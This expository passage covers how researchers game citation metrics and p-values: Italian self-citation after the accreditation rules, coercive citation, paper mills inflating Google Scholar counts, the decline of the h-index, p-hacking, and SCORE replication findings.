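A country's inwardness can be high without any gaming. American papers, for example, get many citations from other American papers partly because there are so many of them. Baccini and colleagues therefore compared changes over time in the G10, a group of eleven rich countries. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.82 percentage points, not far from the group's average of 1.24. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.29 points, while the average rise was 3.98 and the second-largest, Germany's, was 5.47. By 2016 Italy's inwardness was 30.73%, behind only that of the United States. Its rise was the largest in 23 of 27 fields.

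Counting citations by country also picks up citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another. If a professor in Pisa and a professor in Bari each add three references to the other's work in every paper, Italy's inwardness increases even though neither professor's self-citations do.

### Other reasons for the rise

International collaboration can also raise inwardness. When an Italian and a French scientist write a paper together, a citation from any French paper counts toward Italy's inwardness. But Italy ended the period with the least international collaboration of the European countries in the group, and its rate had not risen unusually. Italian scientists might instead have moved to narrower topics, where they had fewer people to cite besides themselves. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but the move would have had to happen in most fields at about the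 same time, and only in Italy.

Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, point out other weaknesses. Inwardness is a ratio, so it can rise because foreign citations fall. If 30 of a country's 100 citations are domestic and it loses ten foreign ones, its inwardness rises from 30% to 33% even though domestic citations haven't changed. The measure also covers company scientists, who had little need for accreditation, and the humanities, where the rule did not count citations.

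Baccini and Petrovich's *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) revealed another flaw in the original study. That study had counted citations up to 2016 for every paper, so papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect them and papers from 2016 had one. Scientists tend to cite their own work sooner than other people do, which made recent papers look more inward in every country. Baccini and Petrovich counted only citations from the year of publication and the year after. Measured this way, inwardness fell in most countries instead of rising, but Italy still pulled away from the rest of the G10 starting in 2010.

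This correction makes the timing harder to explain. The ministry published the accreditation criteria only in June 2012. Baccini and colleagues had explained the divergence's early start by noting that a paper written in 2013 can cite one from 2010 and so raise the 2010 figure. With the shorter window, citations from 2013 no longer affect that figure. Italian scientists may have reacted to the law before they knew the details, or some of the divergence may have had another cause.

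### Which professors cited themselves more

Following individual scientists gives a better test. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues summarise their study of 886 scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014 in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (2018). Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering used the citation indicators. Applied economics instead required a minimum number of books or papers in approved journals, and self-citations in that field did not rise significantly.

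Among assistant professors in the other three fields, self-citations per article rose by 179% in managerial engineering, 73% in psychiatry and 33% in genetics. The 179% rise was only 0.85 extra self-citations per article. Economists needed accreditation as much as geneticists did, so wanting a promotion does not seem to have been enough to raise self-citations unless the promotion depended on citations. But economics is the only comparison field, and economists may differ from geneticists in other ways.

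Abramo and colleagues followed far more people, 15,037 professors in the sciences, engineering and psychology. Their average number of self-citations per publication rose from 1.74 in the five years up to 2012 to 2.00 in the next five. After allowing for other influences, such as how many earlier papers each professor had available to cite, the increase was 9.5%. The rate jumped in 2013, when the first papers written after the criteria came out would have started to appear.

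| Professors | What citations could still bring them under the rule | Change in self-citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate, not accredited in 2012 | Accreditation for promotion | +15.0% |
| Full | A seat on an accreditation committee | +9.9% |
| Assistant, accredited in 2012 | A later accreditation as full professor | +4.2% |
| Associate, accredited in 2012 | No further accreditation needed | +3.3% |

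The people with the most to gain increased their self-citations the most. Full professors fit this pattern less well, because their increase was larger than that of assistant professors, who still had a promotion ahead of them. Some of the full professors' increase may have come from their junior co-authors, because when one paper cites another, it counts as a self-citation for everyone who worked on both.

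Part of the gap between the groups may be regression to the mean. Before 2013, the professors who won accreditation cited themselves 10% to 13% more than full professors with similar records, while those without accreditation cited themselves about 12% less. Unusually high and low figures tend to move back toward the average, which alone would make the accredited professors look restrained and the others opportunistic.

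The same early figures suggest that the rule favoured self-citation before most people could respond to it. Professors who already cited themselves a lot had higher citation counts, which would have helped them pass. They may simply have had long research programmes that built on their own results. Even if nobody games the count, a university system that uses this proxy to promote people will fill its senior ranks with frequent self-citers, and their students may learn the habit.

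It is unclear how much of the later increase was gaming. Some professors surely added references that their papers did not need. Others may have taken more care to cite their own relevant work once they knew that citations counted, which is closer to a shift of effort. About 41% of the professors did not increase their self-citation rate, and only 22 of 14,259 had extreme increases. Most of the rise seems to have come from many professors adding an occasional reference.

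D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) object in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* that Italy's leading scientists behaved normally. In a ranking of the world's most cited scientists in 2017, they found that the 2,303 Italians mostly cited themselves about as much as their French, German and Japanese counterparts. But 48 of the Italians (2.08%) had at least as many self-citations as citations from everyone else. In the five other countries they examined, the share ranged from 0.21% to 0.56%.

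Some of those 48 may have done nothing unusual, because the ranking counts a citation by any co-author as a self-citation. Abramo and colleagues checked one Italian researcher for whom 92% of citations were self-citations by that definition. When they counted only the researcher's own references, the share was below 25%.

Seeber and colleagues recommend leaving self-citations out of the count. Abramo and colleagues reply that this would discard ten legitimate self-citations to remove one doubtful one, and would penalise productive scientists in specialised fields. It would also leave citation clubs untouched. They also don't think the rule was a failure overall, because Abramo and D'Angelo had found in earlier work that far fewer unproductive scholars won promotion after the reform.

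### Twelve countries out of fifty

Italy was one of several countries that departed from the general decline in self-citation. Baccini and Petrovich found unusual trends in 12 of the 50 countries they studied, including Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Colombia. All 12 had introduced policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. Malaysia's plan for improving publication quality had a single indicator, the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations. Indonesia combined papers, citations and the h-index into a score that affected grants, promotions and salaries. Several of the top scorers had cited themselves excessively or joined groups whose members cited one another.

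Belgium, Croatia and Sweden also use citations to evaluate universities, but their self-citation rates followed the usual pattern. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that citation incentives change behaviour more when they directly affect a researcher's own career and pay.

However, they looked closely at policy only in the countries that already stood out, so strong rewards may also exist in some of the other 38. China is one of these 38 by their stricter measure, which counts only authors' citations of their own work. The share of such citations in China fell by 22 percentage points between 1996 and 2018, although Chinese universities paid authors large bonuses for most of that time. The bonuses were for papers in particular journals, so authors could not earn them by citing their old work.

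### Citations on demand

Scientists can cite their own work without help, but a journal editor who wants more citations has to get them from authors. Editors have some power over authors who want to publish in their journals.

In 2012, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong surveyed American academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business about journal editors coercing authors to cite their journals. They called a request coercive if the editor asked for more citations to the journal without naming relevant articles or suggesting that the manuscript had missed anything, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012). The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports that 40% of the 6,672 respondents knew of the practice and half of those had experienced it. The true share could be lower, because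 people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

The editor's reward is a higher impact factor. If a journal has 200 recent articles and an impact factor of 3, the editor can raise it to 4 by getting authors to cite two of those articles in each of 100 papers.

In the same survey, 86% of respondents called coercion inappropriate, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for it (Masip 2012, *Coercive citations in academic journals*). Editors usually targeted junior academics, who were more likely to give in. Editors coerce citations to game their journal's impact factor. Authors gain nothing from that score, and comply because young academics need the paper.

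Reviewers can also demand citations to their own work. *Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations on the blog Retraction Watch about a computer scientist at a Chinese university who had published more than 440 articles in ten years. By 2025 these had over 23,000 citations. The economist María de los Ángeles Oviedo García looked up which editors and reviewers had handled the articles. She concluded that the researcher's co-authors, more than 1,000 in all, passed reviewing assignments to one another and then insisted that authors cite the group's work.

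The researcher categorically denies any coordination or pressure. Scientists in a small field often review and cite one another, and outsiders can more easily see who reviewed a paper than why its authors added a reference. If the allegations are right, no member of the group could have done this gaming alone.

### Citations for sale

Researchers can buy citations. In 2024 Reese Richardson, who later led the study of paper mills described above, saw a paper mill's advertisement offering to raise customers' citation counts. It showed the profiles of 18 apparent customers on Google Scholar, a free search engine that finds papers automatically and counts their citations. Richardson (2024) reports in *Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry* that these customers had bought between 50 and 500 citations each.

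The company generated nonsense mathematics papers with a program called Mathgen, signed some of them with names like Pythagoras and Galileo, and inserted references to the customer's work. It uploaded the files to ResearchGate, a social network for academics, and waited for Google Scholar to index them. Someone then deleted the files, but Google Scholar kept counting the citations.

Richardson and a colleague tried the method with his grandmother's cat, Larry, as the author. They generated 12 papers by "Larry Richardson" and 12 more that each cited all of Larry's, which should have given Larry 144 citations and an h-index of 12. For some reason Google Scholar missed the citations to one of Larry's papers, so he ended up with 132 citations and an h-index of 11. The work took about an hour, plus two weeks of waiting.

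Google Scholar removed Larry's papers after a week. At that point it had not removed the fake papers that cited the company's customers.

*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes a similar experiment with a fictional researcher. After the team uploaded 20 articles written by ChatGPT to three servers for unreviewed papers, the researcher had 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers that each cited the other 19 would produce those totals. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas had already used false papers to inflate citation counts in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013).

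These experiments are pure gaming, because the citations have no science behind them. They also show that people can game citations for reasons other than advancing a career, since Richardson wanted to expose a weakness in the system. Someone still had to understand how citations were counted and decide to exploit it, although a script could have done nearly all of the work.

Other databases are harder to manipulate. Richardson found no evidence that the company had raised its customers' counts in Scopus, which indexes selected journals. To get false citations into such a database, a person usually has to place them in a journal, with the help of a careless or cooperative editor. Italy calculated its indicators from Scopus and the Web of Science, so Larry's citations would not have counted toward promotion there.

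### What a high score still means

Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers and leaves out people whose records look suspicious. *Why Citations Are Moribund* (Woelert, 2026) reports that Clarivate excluded about 2,400 researchers in 2025 and listed about 6,900. The reasons for exclusion include publishing implausibly many papers as well as apparent attempts to inflate citations, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the 2,400 had gamed anything.

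Retractions are another way to check scientists with high scores. *Linking citation and retraction data* (2025) matched a database of retractions to a list of 217,097 scientists with the most citations over their careers. Of these, 7,083, or 3.3%, had at least one retracted paper, excluding retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault. On a list based on citations in 2023 alone, the share was 4.0%. Among scientists on the career list from Pakistan, one of the 12 countries with unusual self-citation trends, the share was 27.8%.

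The scientists with retractions also had higher self-citation rates, but they had published more papers. More papers mean more chances of a retraction and more earlier work to cite, so the link could exist without any gaming. Since retractions can also follow honest mistakes, the link doesn't establish that people who inflate their citations cut corners elsewhere.

None of this shows whether the h-index still separates good scientists from mediocre ones. Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner tested this more directly in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021). They compared scientists' citation records with their scientific awards across four fields, and found that the correlation between the h-index and awards had fallen substantially. Awards are an imperfect guide to merit, since committees can be slow or partial. But the h-index had matched the judgement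 of other scientists reasonably well when it was new, and that match had become worse.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. If the same 1,000 physicists co-author 60 papers with at least 200 citations each, all of them have an h-index of at least 60. This can make the index less informative even if nobody cares about their score. But some of the growth in author lists is strategic. Woelert recalls interviewing scientists at Australian universities about 15 years ago. They described co-authorship as a game that raised their counts without much extra work.

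As a remedy, Koltun and Hafner propose dividing each paper's citations among its authors before calculating h. The resulting index matched awards better than h did. If each of the physicist's 60 papers has exactly 200 citations, each author gets 0.2 of a citation per paper, and everyone's index falls to zero. Larry would keep his index of 11 because he was the sole author of his papers.

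## P-hacking: how honest-looking analysis produces false results

Journals prefer significant results, so a researcher can make a study easier to publish by p-hacking, which means analysing the same data in several ways until one gives the wanted significance, then reporting that one without mentioning the others. Each complete set of analysis choices (the data, variables, exclusions, model and test) is called a specification.

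### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a drug does nothing and a researcher tests it at the 0.05 threshold. The test correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. If the researcher runs k tests on unrelated outcomes, the probability that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

If a researcher tests unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level and no real effects exist, the chance of finding at least one false effect is 23% with five outcomes, 51% with 14 and 64% with 20.

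The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and tests on the same people rarely are. Weighing patients in kilograms and again in pounds gives two tests that always have the same result, so the chance of a false positive stays at 5%. For two unrelated outcomes, it would be 9.75%. For correlated outcomes, like anxiety and mood in the sleep course example, it is somewhere in between.

### How a song made students younger

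Even a researcher who measures only one or two things can run into this problem. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how quickly a few ordinary choices raise the chance of a false positive. They simulated 15,000 samples with 20 people in each group and no real effect, drawing every number from the same distribution. Then they counted how often at least one of the analyses open to a researcher was significant.

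| What the researcher may choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender, or to report that the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
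| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each choice looks fairly harmless alone, but three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three models and four ways of comparing the conditions combine into 72 analyses. If these were independent tests, they would almost always produce at least one false positive. They overlap heavily, so the false-positive rate is 61%, about what 18 independent tests would give.

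That is enough for false positives to outnumber real findings. Of the 1,000 compounds described earlier, 900 did not work. If chemists used all of this freedom on each compound, about 546 of the 900 would appear to work. Even if all 100 good compounds passed too, roughly 85% of the significant results would be false. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the four choices together still give a false-positive rate of 21.5%.

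Adding participants until the result is significant may be the hardest choice to recognise as a problem, since more data is usually better. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to stop collecting data. Each extra test is another chance for a fluke to reach significance, and the study ends as soon as one does. If no effect exists, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each new person per group and gives up at 50 will still get a significant result 22% of the time.

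"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the finding is false, although every number in the report was accurate.

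The report had left a lot out. The study really had 34 students, and some of them had listened to a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. The researchers had checked for significance after about every ten participants. They had also asked how old the students felt, how old their mothers were, whether they would enjoy eating at a diner and which Canadian quarterback had won an award, among other things. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

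Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose their rule for stopping data collection, every variable and condition, and the results without any exclusions or adjustments. In their view, researchers want a significant result, face choices with no obviously right answer, and persuade themselves that the choice that produced it was correct. They did not think most researchers were dishonest. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, the researchers who discarded slow reaction times used cutoffs ranging from one second to five, any of which would be easy to defend.

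### The pizza papers

Brian Wansink, who ran a well-known laboratory on eating habits at Cornell University, deliberately searched his data for results and described doing so in a November 2016 blog post. The post was about a visiting graduate student and a study at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet. Retraction Watch's *Backlash prompts prominent nutrition researcher to reanalyze multiple papers* (2017) quotes him calling it a "failed study which had null results". He had expected people who paid half price to eat less, but they ate about as much as everyone else. He gave the student the data and three ideas for other analyses, which led to five papers. He contrasted her with a postdoctoral researcher who had turned down two chances to analyse a dataset and left with far fewer publications.

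Emails that later became public show how broad the search was meant to be. Wansink named eleven groups of diners for the student to analyze separately, including men, women, lunch customers, dinner customers, people who sat near the buffet and people who sat far away. She was then to look for links with five outcomes, including slices of pizza and trips to the buffet. Checking every group against every outcome takes 55 tests, which would produce nearly three significant results on average even if no real links existed.

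Wansink, shocked by the reaction to his post, replied that p-hacking "shouldn't be confused with deep data dives", in which a researcher works out where a hypothesis holds and where it fails. He had a point, because exploring data is a normal way to get ideas, as Simmons and colleagues also say. But readers need to know when results came from a search, and the four pizza papers did not even mention that they used the same diners.

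*Statistical heartburn* (van der Zee, Anaya and Brown, 2017) found about 150 inconsistencies in the four papers using only their published figures. Two of the papers analysed 122 diners, one 105 and one 95. The paper with 95 diners was about guilt and overeating, but it seems to have left out everyone who ate more than three slices. That might have been a mistake, or it might have been one of many exclusions that somebody tried. Nobody could check, because Wansink refused to share the data, which he called proprietary.

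In April 2017 a Cornell review of Wansink's work found many mistakes but no misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *Another retraction hits high-profile food researcher under fire* (2017). A second investigation did find misconduct, listing misreported data, problematic statistics, poor record-keeping and inappropriate authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018). One of Wansink's critics told the public radio station WRVO (2018) that material Cornell released later also mentioned data falsification. Wansink admitted to errors and bad record-keeping but denied fraud. He retired in 2019, and by 2022 journals had retracted 18 of his papers, one twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Cornell food marketing researcher who retired after misconduct finding is publishing again* (2022).

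The retracted papers include two that Wansink wrote with the visiting student, and journals corrected three others, BuzzFeed News' *An Ivy League Food Scientist Is Retracting Yet Another Paper* reports. JAMA retracted six more of his papers because Cornell could not vouch for the results without the original data, according to Time. One paper, which claimed that stickers of Elmo from *Sesame Street* made schoolchildren choose apples over cookies, was retracted twice, the second time after Wansink admitted that the children were preschoolers.

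Missing surveys and wrong ages are easier to prove than p-hacking, because a published paper doesn't show the analyses its authors left out. The critics started looking only because Wansink had described his methods in public, apparently believing they were good advice for students. The case therefore shows a deliberate search for significant results unusually clearly, but it is a poor guide to how common such searches are. It also mixes p-hacking with plain error and possibly something worse.

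### One analysis is enough

Many researchers accused of p-hacking reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is no defence if their choice of analysis depended on the data.

Suppose a study tests whether a new teaching method raises test scores, using equal numbers of boys and girls. The researcher plots the results, sees a larger difference among the girls and tests only the girls. If the method does nothing, the chance of a significant result is 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both sexes and reported the better result. If the boys had shown the larger difference, the researcher would have tested them instead, but the p-value is calculated as though the girls had been chosen in advance.

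Gelman and Loken give the example of a mathematics test with questions about either health care or the military. The theory is that Democrats will do better on the health care questions and Republicans on the military ones. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can suggest that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the theory, and the researcher would honestly remember having had a single hypothesis all along.

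They found the same problem in published work. One paper linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth, but the link depended on the men's social class. In the American sample, this result was not significant until the researchers removed two questions from the scale that measured those views. The researchers said the two questions were unreliable in the United States, which may well be true, but they decided to remove them after seeing the American data.

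Gelman and Loken defend criticising scientists for analyses they never ran, which can seem unfair. They argue that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning, because a p-value depends on samples that the researcher might have drawn but didn't. Calculating it correctly requires knowing what the researcher would have done with those samples.

A perfect correction is impossible because nobody can list all the analyses that a researcher might have run. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the true error rate in the arm study was 10% or 50%. The finding could still be true. This argument applies most strongly to small studies of weak effects with noisy measurements. If a treatment doubles the survival rate among thousands of patients, almost any reasonable analysis will detect it.

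### Too many results just over the line

Readers usually can't tell whether a single paper involved p-hacking, but the results of many papers together can reveal it. Economists often work with the z-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. This threshold is a convention, so without selection a large collection of studies should contain about as many results slightly below it as slightly above.

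Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, collected 21,740 test results from 684 articles in 25 leading economics journals. They compared four ways of estimating what causes what:

- A randomised controlled trial assigns people to a treatment by chance.
- A regression discontinuity study compares people on either side of a cutoff, such as students who narrowly won or narrowly missed a scholarship.
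- A difference-in-differences study compares how two groups change over time when a policy affects only one of them, much as Butler compared Australia's universities with its hospitals.
- An instrumental variables study relies on some outside influence that changes who gets a treatment and should affect the outcome in no other way. For example, an economist might use the distance to the nearest college to estimate how education affects pay.

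Among results with z-values between 1.76 and 2.16, significant results outnumbered insignificant ones by 18% in instrumental variables studies, 25% in difference-in-differences studies and 3% in regression discontinuity studies. Randomised trials had slightly fewer significant results than insignificant ones. Economics as a whole looked better than political science and sociology. Its ratio of results just above the significance threshold to results just below was 1.10, compared with more than 2 in earlier samples from those two fields.

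Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how many results were missing. They assumed that nobody needs to manipulate a result with a z above 5, fitted a smooth curve to those results and extended it to lower z values. For instrumental variables, about 16% of the insignificant results that the curve predicted were missing, compared with 1.5% for randomised trials. These figures depend on the shape of the curve, so the contrast between methods is more reliable than either number.

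The finding in *Methods Matter* about difference-in-differences studies did not hold up well. Papers print rounded numbers, and an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z of exactly 2, just over the 5% significance threshold. Before rounding, the ratio could have been anything from 1 to 5. When Kranz and Pütz (2022) adjusted for this in a comment on the paper, the evidence of bunching at the threshold disappeared for these studies. In their reply, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) called this their "shakiest finding" and noted that the comment had replicated the others. The evidence of p-hacking is therefore stronger for instrumental variables studies than for difference-in-differences studies.

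Those studies also show bunching in the statistic economists use to check that the outside influence is strongly related to the treatment. By convention, this statistic should be above 10, and the 2,175 in the sample included a surplus just above that threshold. The weaker that relationship was, the more the study's main results clustered around the usual significance thresholds.

Bunching can miss a lot of p-hacking. Someone who runs twenty analyses and reports the smallest p-value may get a z of 3, well above the significance threshold. This is one reason to be cautious about ranking whole literatures by bunching. Marginal Revolution's *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020) quotes a blog post that goes further and rejects the inference that literatures with more bunching are less trustworthy.

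### Journals' choices and researchers' choices

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and reject the rest, can also cause bunching without any p-hacking. Suppose 100 results fall just below the significance threshold and 100 just above it. If journals reject half of those below, readers see 50 below and 100 above. If journals publish everything but researchers rework a third of the results below the threshold until they pass, readers see 67 below and 133 above. Either way, readers see twice as many results above the threshold as below it.

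Selection by journals and p-hacking by researchers should produce different patterns further above the significance threshold. A journal that favors significant results has little reason to prefer a z of 4 to a z of 2, so its choices raise the share of significant results across the whole range. A researcher who tries analyses until one is significant will mostly add results just above 1.96. According to Brodeur and colleagues' curve, instrumental variables studies had 30% too many results between 1.96 and 2.58 but only 8% too many between 2.58 and 5. If the curve is right, this pattern fits p-hacking better than selection by journals.

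A more direct approach is to look at papers before journals have judged them. Brodeur and colleagues found earlier drafts of 279 of the articles they studied, and the results in the drafts bunched just as much as those in the published versions. But all of these drafts were eventually published, so the comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected.

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) solved this by studying more than 700 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading journal in applied economics, including those that were rejected. The test statistics already bunched around the significance threshold at submission. Editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without review, while reviewers tended to favour significant results. These tendencies roughly offset each other, so peer review as a whole hardly changed the pattern.

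So journals' decisions can't explain all of the bunching. Some of the rest might not be p-hacking either, because economists may abandon projects with null results before submitting them. The submissions would then bunch even if each paper contained a single honest analysis. Authors who expect journals to reject null results would have good reason to abandon these projects, even if editors are more willing to publish such results than authors think.

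Restricting researchers' choices may reduce p-hacking. Some economists register a trial publicly before running it, and some also write a pre-analysis plan that fixes the specification in advance. *Do pre-registration and pre-analysis plans reduce p-hacking and publication bias?*, a Global Labor Organization discussion paper, examines 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference. Trials with a complete plan showed significantly less p-hacking, as one would expect if the freedom to choose specifications was causing it, though economists who write full plans may also be more careful in other ways. Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known, restrict the journal's choice as well as the researcher's.

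### What a motive adds

Having many possible analyses raises the false-positive rate only when the choice of which to report depends on the results. A researcher who picked one of the 72 analyses at random, before seeing any data, would get a false positive 5% of the time. In Simmons and colleagues' simulation, choosing based on the results raised the rate to 61%, without any career incentive. A curious researcher who follows up the largest difference in a plot can make the same kind of choice without noticing.

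Researchers with a motive to find a result search for longer. One of Wansink's collaborators told him that he had run 400 analyses on an experiment about eating and television, "to no avail". Curiosity alone probably wouldn't lead someone to run that many. The same motive also encourages researchers to leave out the analyses that failed. Simmons and colleagues thought that their song experiment would be nearly impossible to publish if they reported it in full.

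Researchers with secure jobs can still have motives to p-hack. Wansink held an endowed professorship, but he wanted publications for his students and press coverage for his laboratory. He told colleagues he hoped the study of apples and Elmo would "go virally big time".

Motive is less useful for explaining why results bunch more with some methods than with others. Economists who run trials presumably want to publish as much as those who use instrumental variables, and Brodeur and colleagues found that the gap barely changed when they controlled for authors' experience and the prestige of their universities. Instrumental variables studies involve more choices, so researchers have more possible results to search through. But when economists used the same technique inside randomised trials, to account for people who didn't take the treatment they were assigned, the results bunched much less.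 Brodeur and colleagues suspect this is partly because of how reviewers and editors receive the method. A trial that finds no effect is still informative and may be publishable as it stands.

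## The replication crisis: how much of it do incentives explain?

If researchers search their data for significant results and journals prefer to print them, many published findings should fail to hold up when the studies are repeated with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Nearly all the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were on average about half as large. The result made "replication crisis" a familiar phrase, and many scientists blamed the pressure to publish.

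Findings can also fail to replicate when nobody has done anything wrong. We can therefore infer little about incentives from the failure rate until we know how much of it other causes would produce.

### Testing 274 claims again

In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published the results of a much larger test in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The test was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to see whether people or machines could predict which findings would hold up. Researchers repeated the studies to check those predictions.

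The study began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Of these, 1,500 were eligible for replication. Every claim had to be a positive result, which usually meant a p-value below 0.05. The papers replicated were not a random subset of the eligible ones, because each needed a team with the skills, time and money to repeat it. Teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Psychology papers made up 25% of those eligible but 35% of those replicated.

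Each team registered its plan in advance, after independent reviewers had checked it, along with an author of the original study if one was willing. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not used. The samples were large enough that, if the true effect was exactly the size originally reported, the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting it.

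The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied many claims, and giving each paper equal weight lowers the figure to 49.3%. Another 9.7% of papers had a significant result that went against the original, and 40.4% had no significant result. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

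Success rates ranged from 42.5% of papers in economics to 63.1% in education. There were only 24 papers in economics and 13 in education, so chance could easily produce that gap.

The overall figure also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original estimate to fall inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the new data. A replication can fail this test by finding a larger effect than the original. The highest rate comes from pooling both studies and requiring the combined result to be significant, which makes success more likely because the original result was already positive.

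Verdicts on single papers are even less reliable. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) tried seven methods for judging replication success on artificial pairs of studies with sample sizes like SCORE's. When the true effect was small or zero, one original and one replication often held too little information for a verdict. They recommend only one of the seven methods, and only when both studies have more than about 2,000 participants; the median original study had 218.

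### Repeating the analysis instead of the study

Other SCORE teams went back to the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reran published analyses to see whether they gave the published numbers. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. They tested 143 papers, including some for which they could rebuild the dataset from its sources, and got exactly the same numbers for 53.6% of them and at least roughly the same for 73.5%.

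The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports a rough success rate of 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset. Coding mistakes and vague descriptions of methods can cause this kind of failure even when no one searched for significance.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors, tests how much findings depend on the choice of analysis. For one claim in each of 100 papers, at least five analysts worked independently on the original data and chose their own methods. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

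This puts some limit on how common one kind of p-hacking can be. If most published findings depended on the one specification that happened to work, most other reasonable specifications should have found nothing. But reanalysis can't detect every kind. If a researcher stopped collecting data at a lucky moment, or dropped an experimental condition that didn't work, the false effect is in the data itself, and an honest analyst will find it again.

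### Why honest results shrink

SCORE replicated only positive results. Selecting results this way favors those inflated by luck, so the effects would shrink on replication even if every researcher were honest. Scientists hired for their long publication lists tend to be luckier than average for the same reason.

Suppose a treatment truly raises a score by 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error is √(2/50), or 0.2, so an estimate must exceed 0.39 to be statistically significant. About 17% of the laboratories will get one that high. Their estimates will average about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect. Replications of those studies will average 0.2, a drop of 60%, even though each laboratory ran a single test and reported it accurately. The median correlation in SCORE dropped by a similar amount, 58%.

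The inflated estimate also leads replication teams to recruit too few people. A team that believes the estimate of 0.50 and wants a 99.6% chance of detecting the effect will recruit about 170 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, a sample of that size has only a 45% chance of detecting it, so more than half of these replications would fail even though the treatment works.

Tyner and colleagues checked how selective they had been. They collected all the claims in 200 of the papers, whether significant or not, and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6%) were significant. So they had excluded only about a tenth of the published claims. Most of the selection must have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to accept. Even if every hypothesis in these fields were true and every study had a power of 0.8, honest and complete publication would give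 80% significant results.

### How many significant findings are true

Some published effects shrink to zero because they never existed. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how many to expect. His formula, rewritten with b for the base rate, is:

share of significant findings that are true = (power × b) ÷ (power × b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

The 1,000 compounds described earlier can stand for any 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true. With a power of 0.8, 64% of the significant findings are true. If the power is 0.35, only 35 true effects reach significance, along with the same 45 false positives, and the share that are true falls to 44%.

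Ioannidis then added bias, which covers p-hacking and selective reporting. He used u for the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as findings anyway. If u is 10% and power is 0.8, the 20 true effects that the tests missed yield two more findings, and the 855 correct negatives yield about 86 more false ones. About 39% of the findings are then true (82 out of about 212).

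He also considered fields where several teams study the same question. Suppose five teams each test every hypothesis once, honestly, and readers notice any hypothesis that was significant at least once. Readers would then notice nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses, but also about 204 of the 900 false ones.

| What happens to the 1,000 hypotheses | Share true, power 0.8 | Share true, power 0.35 |
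|---|---|---|
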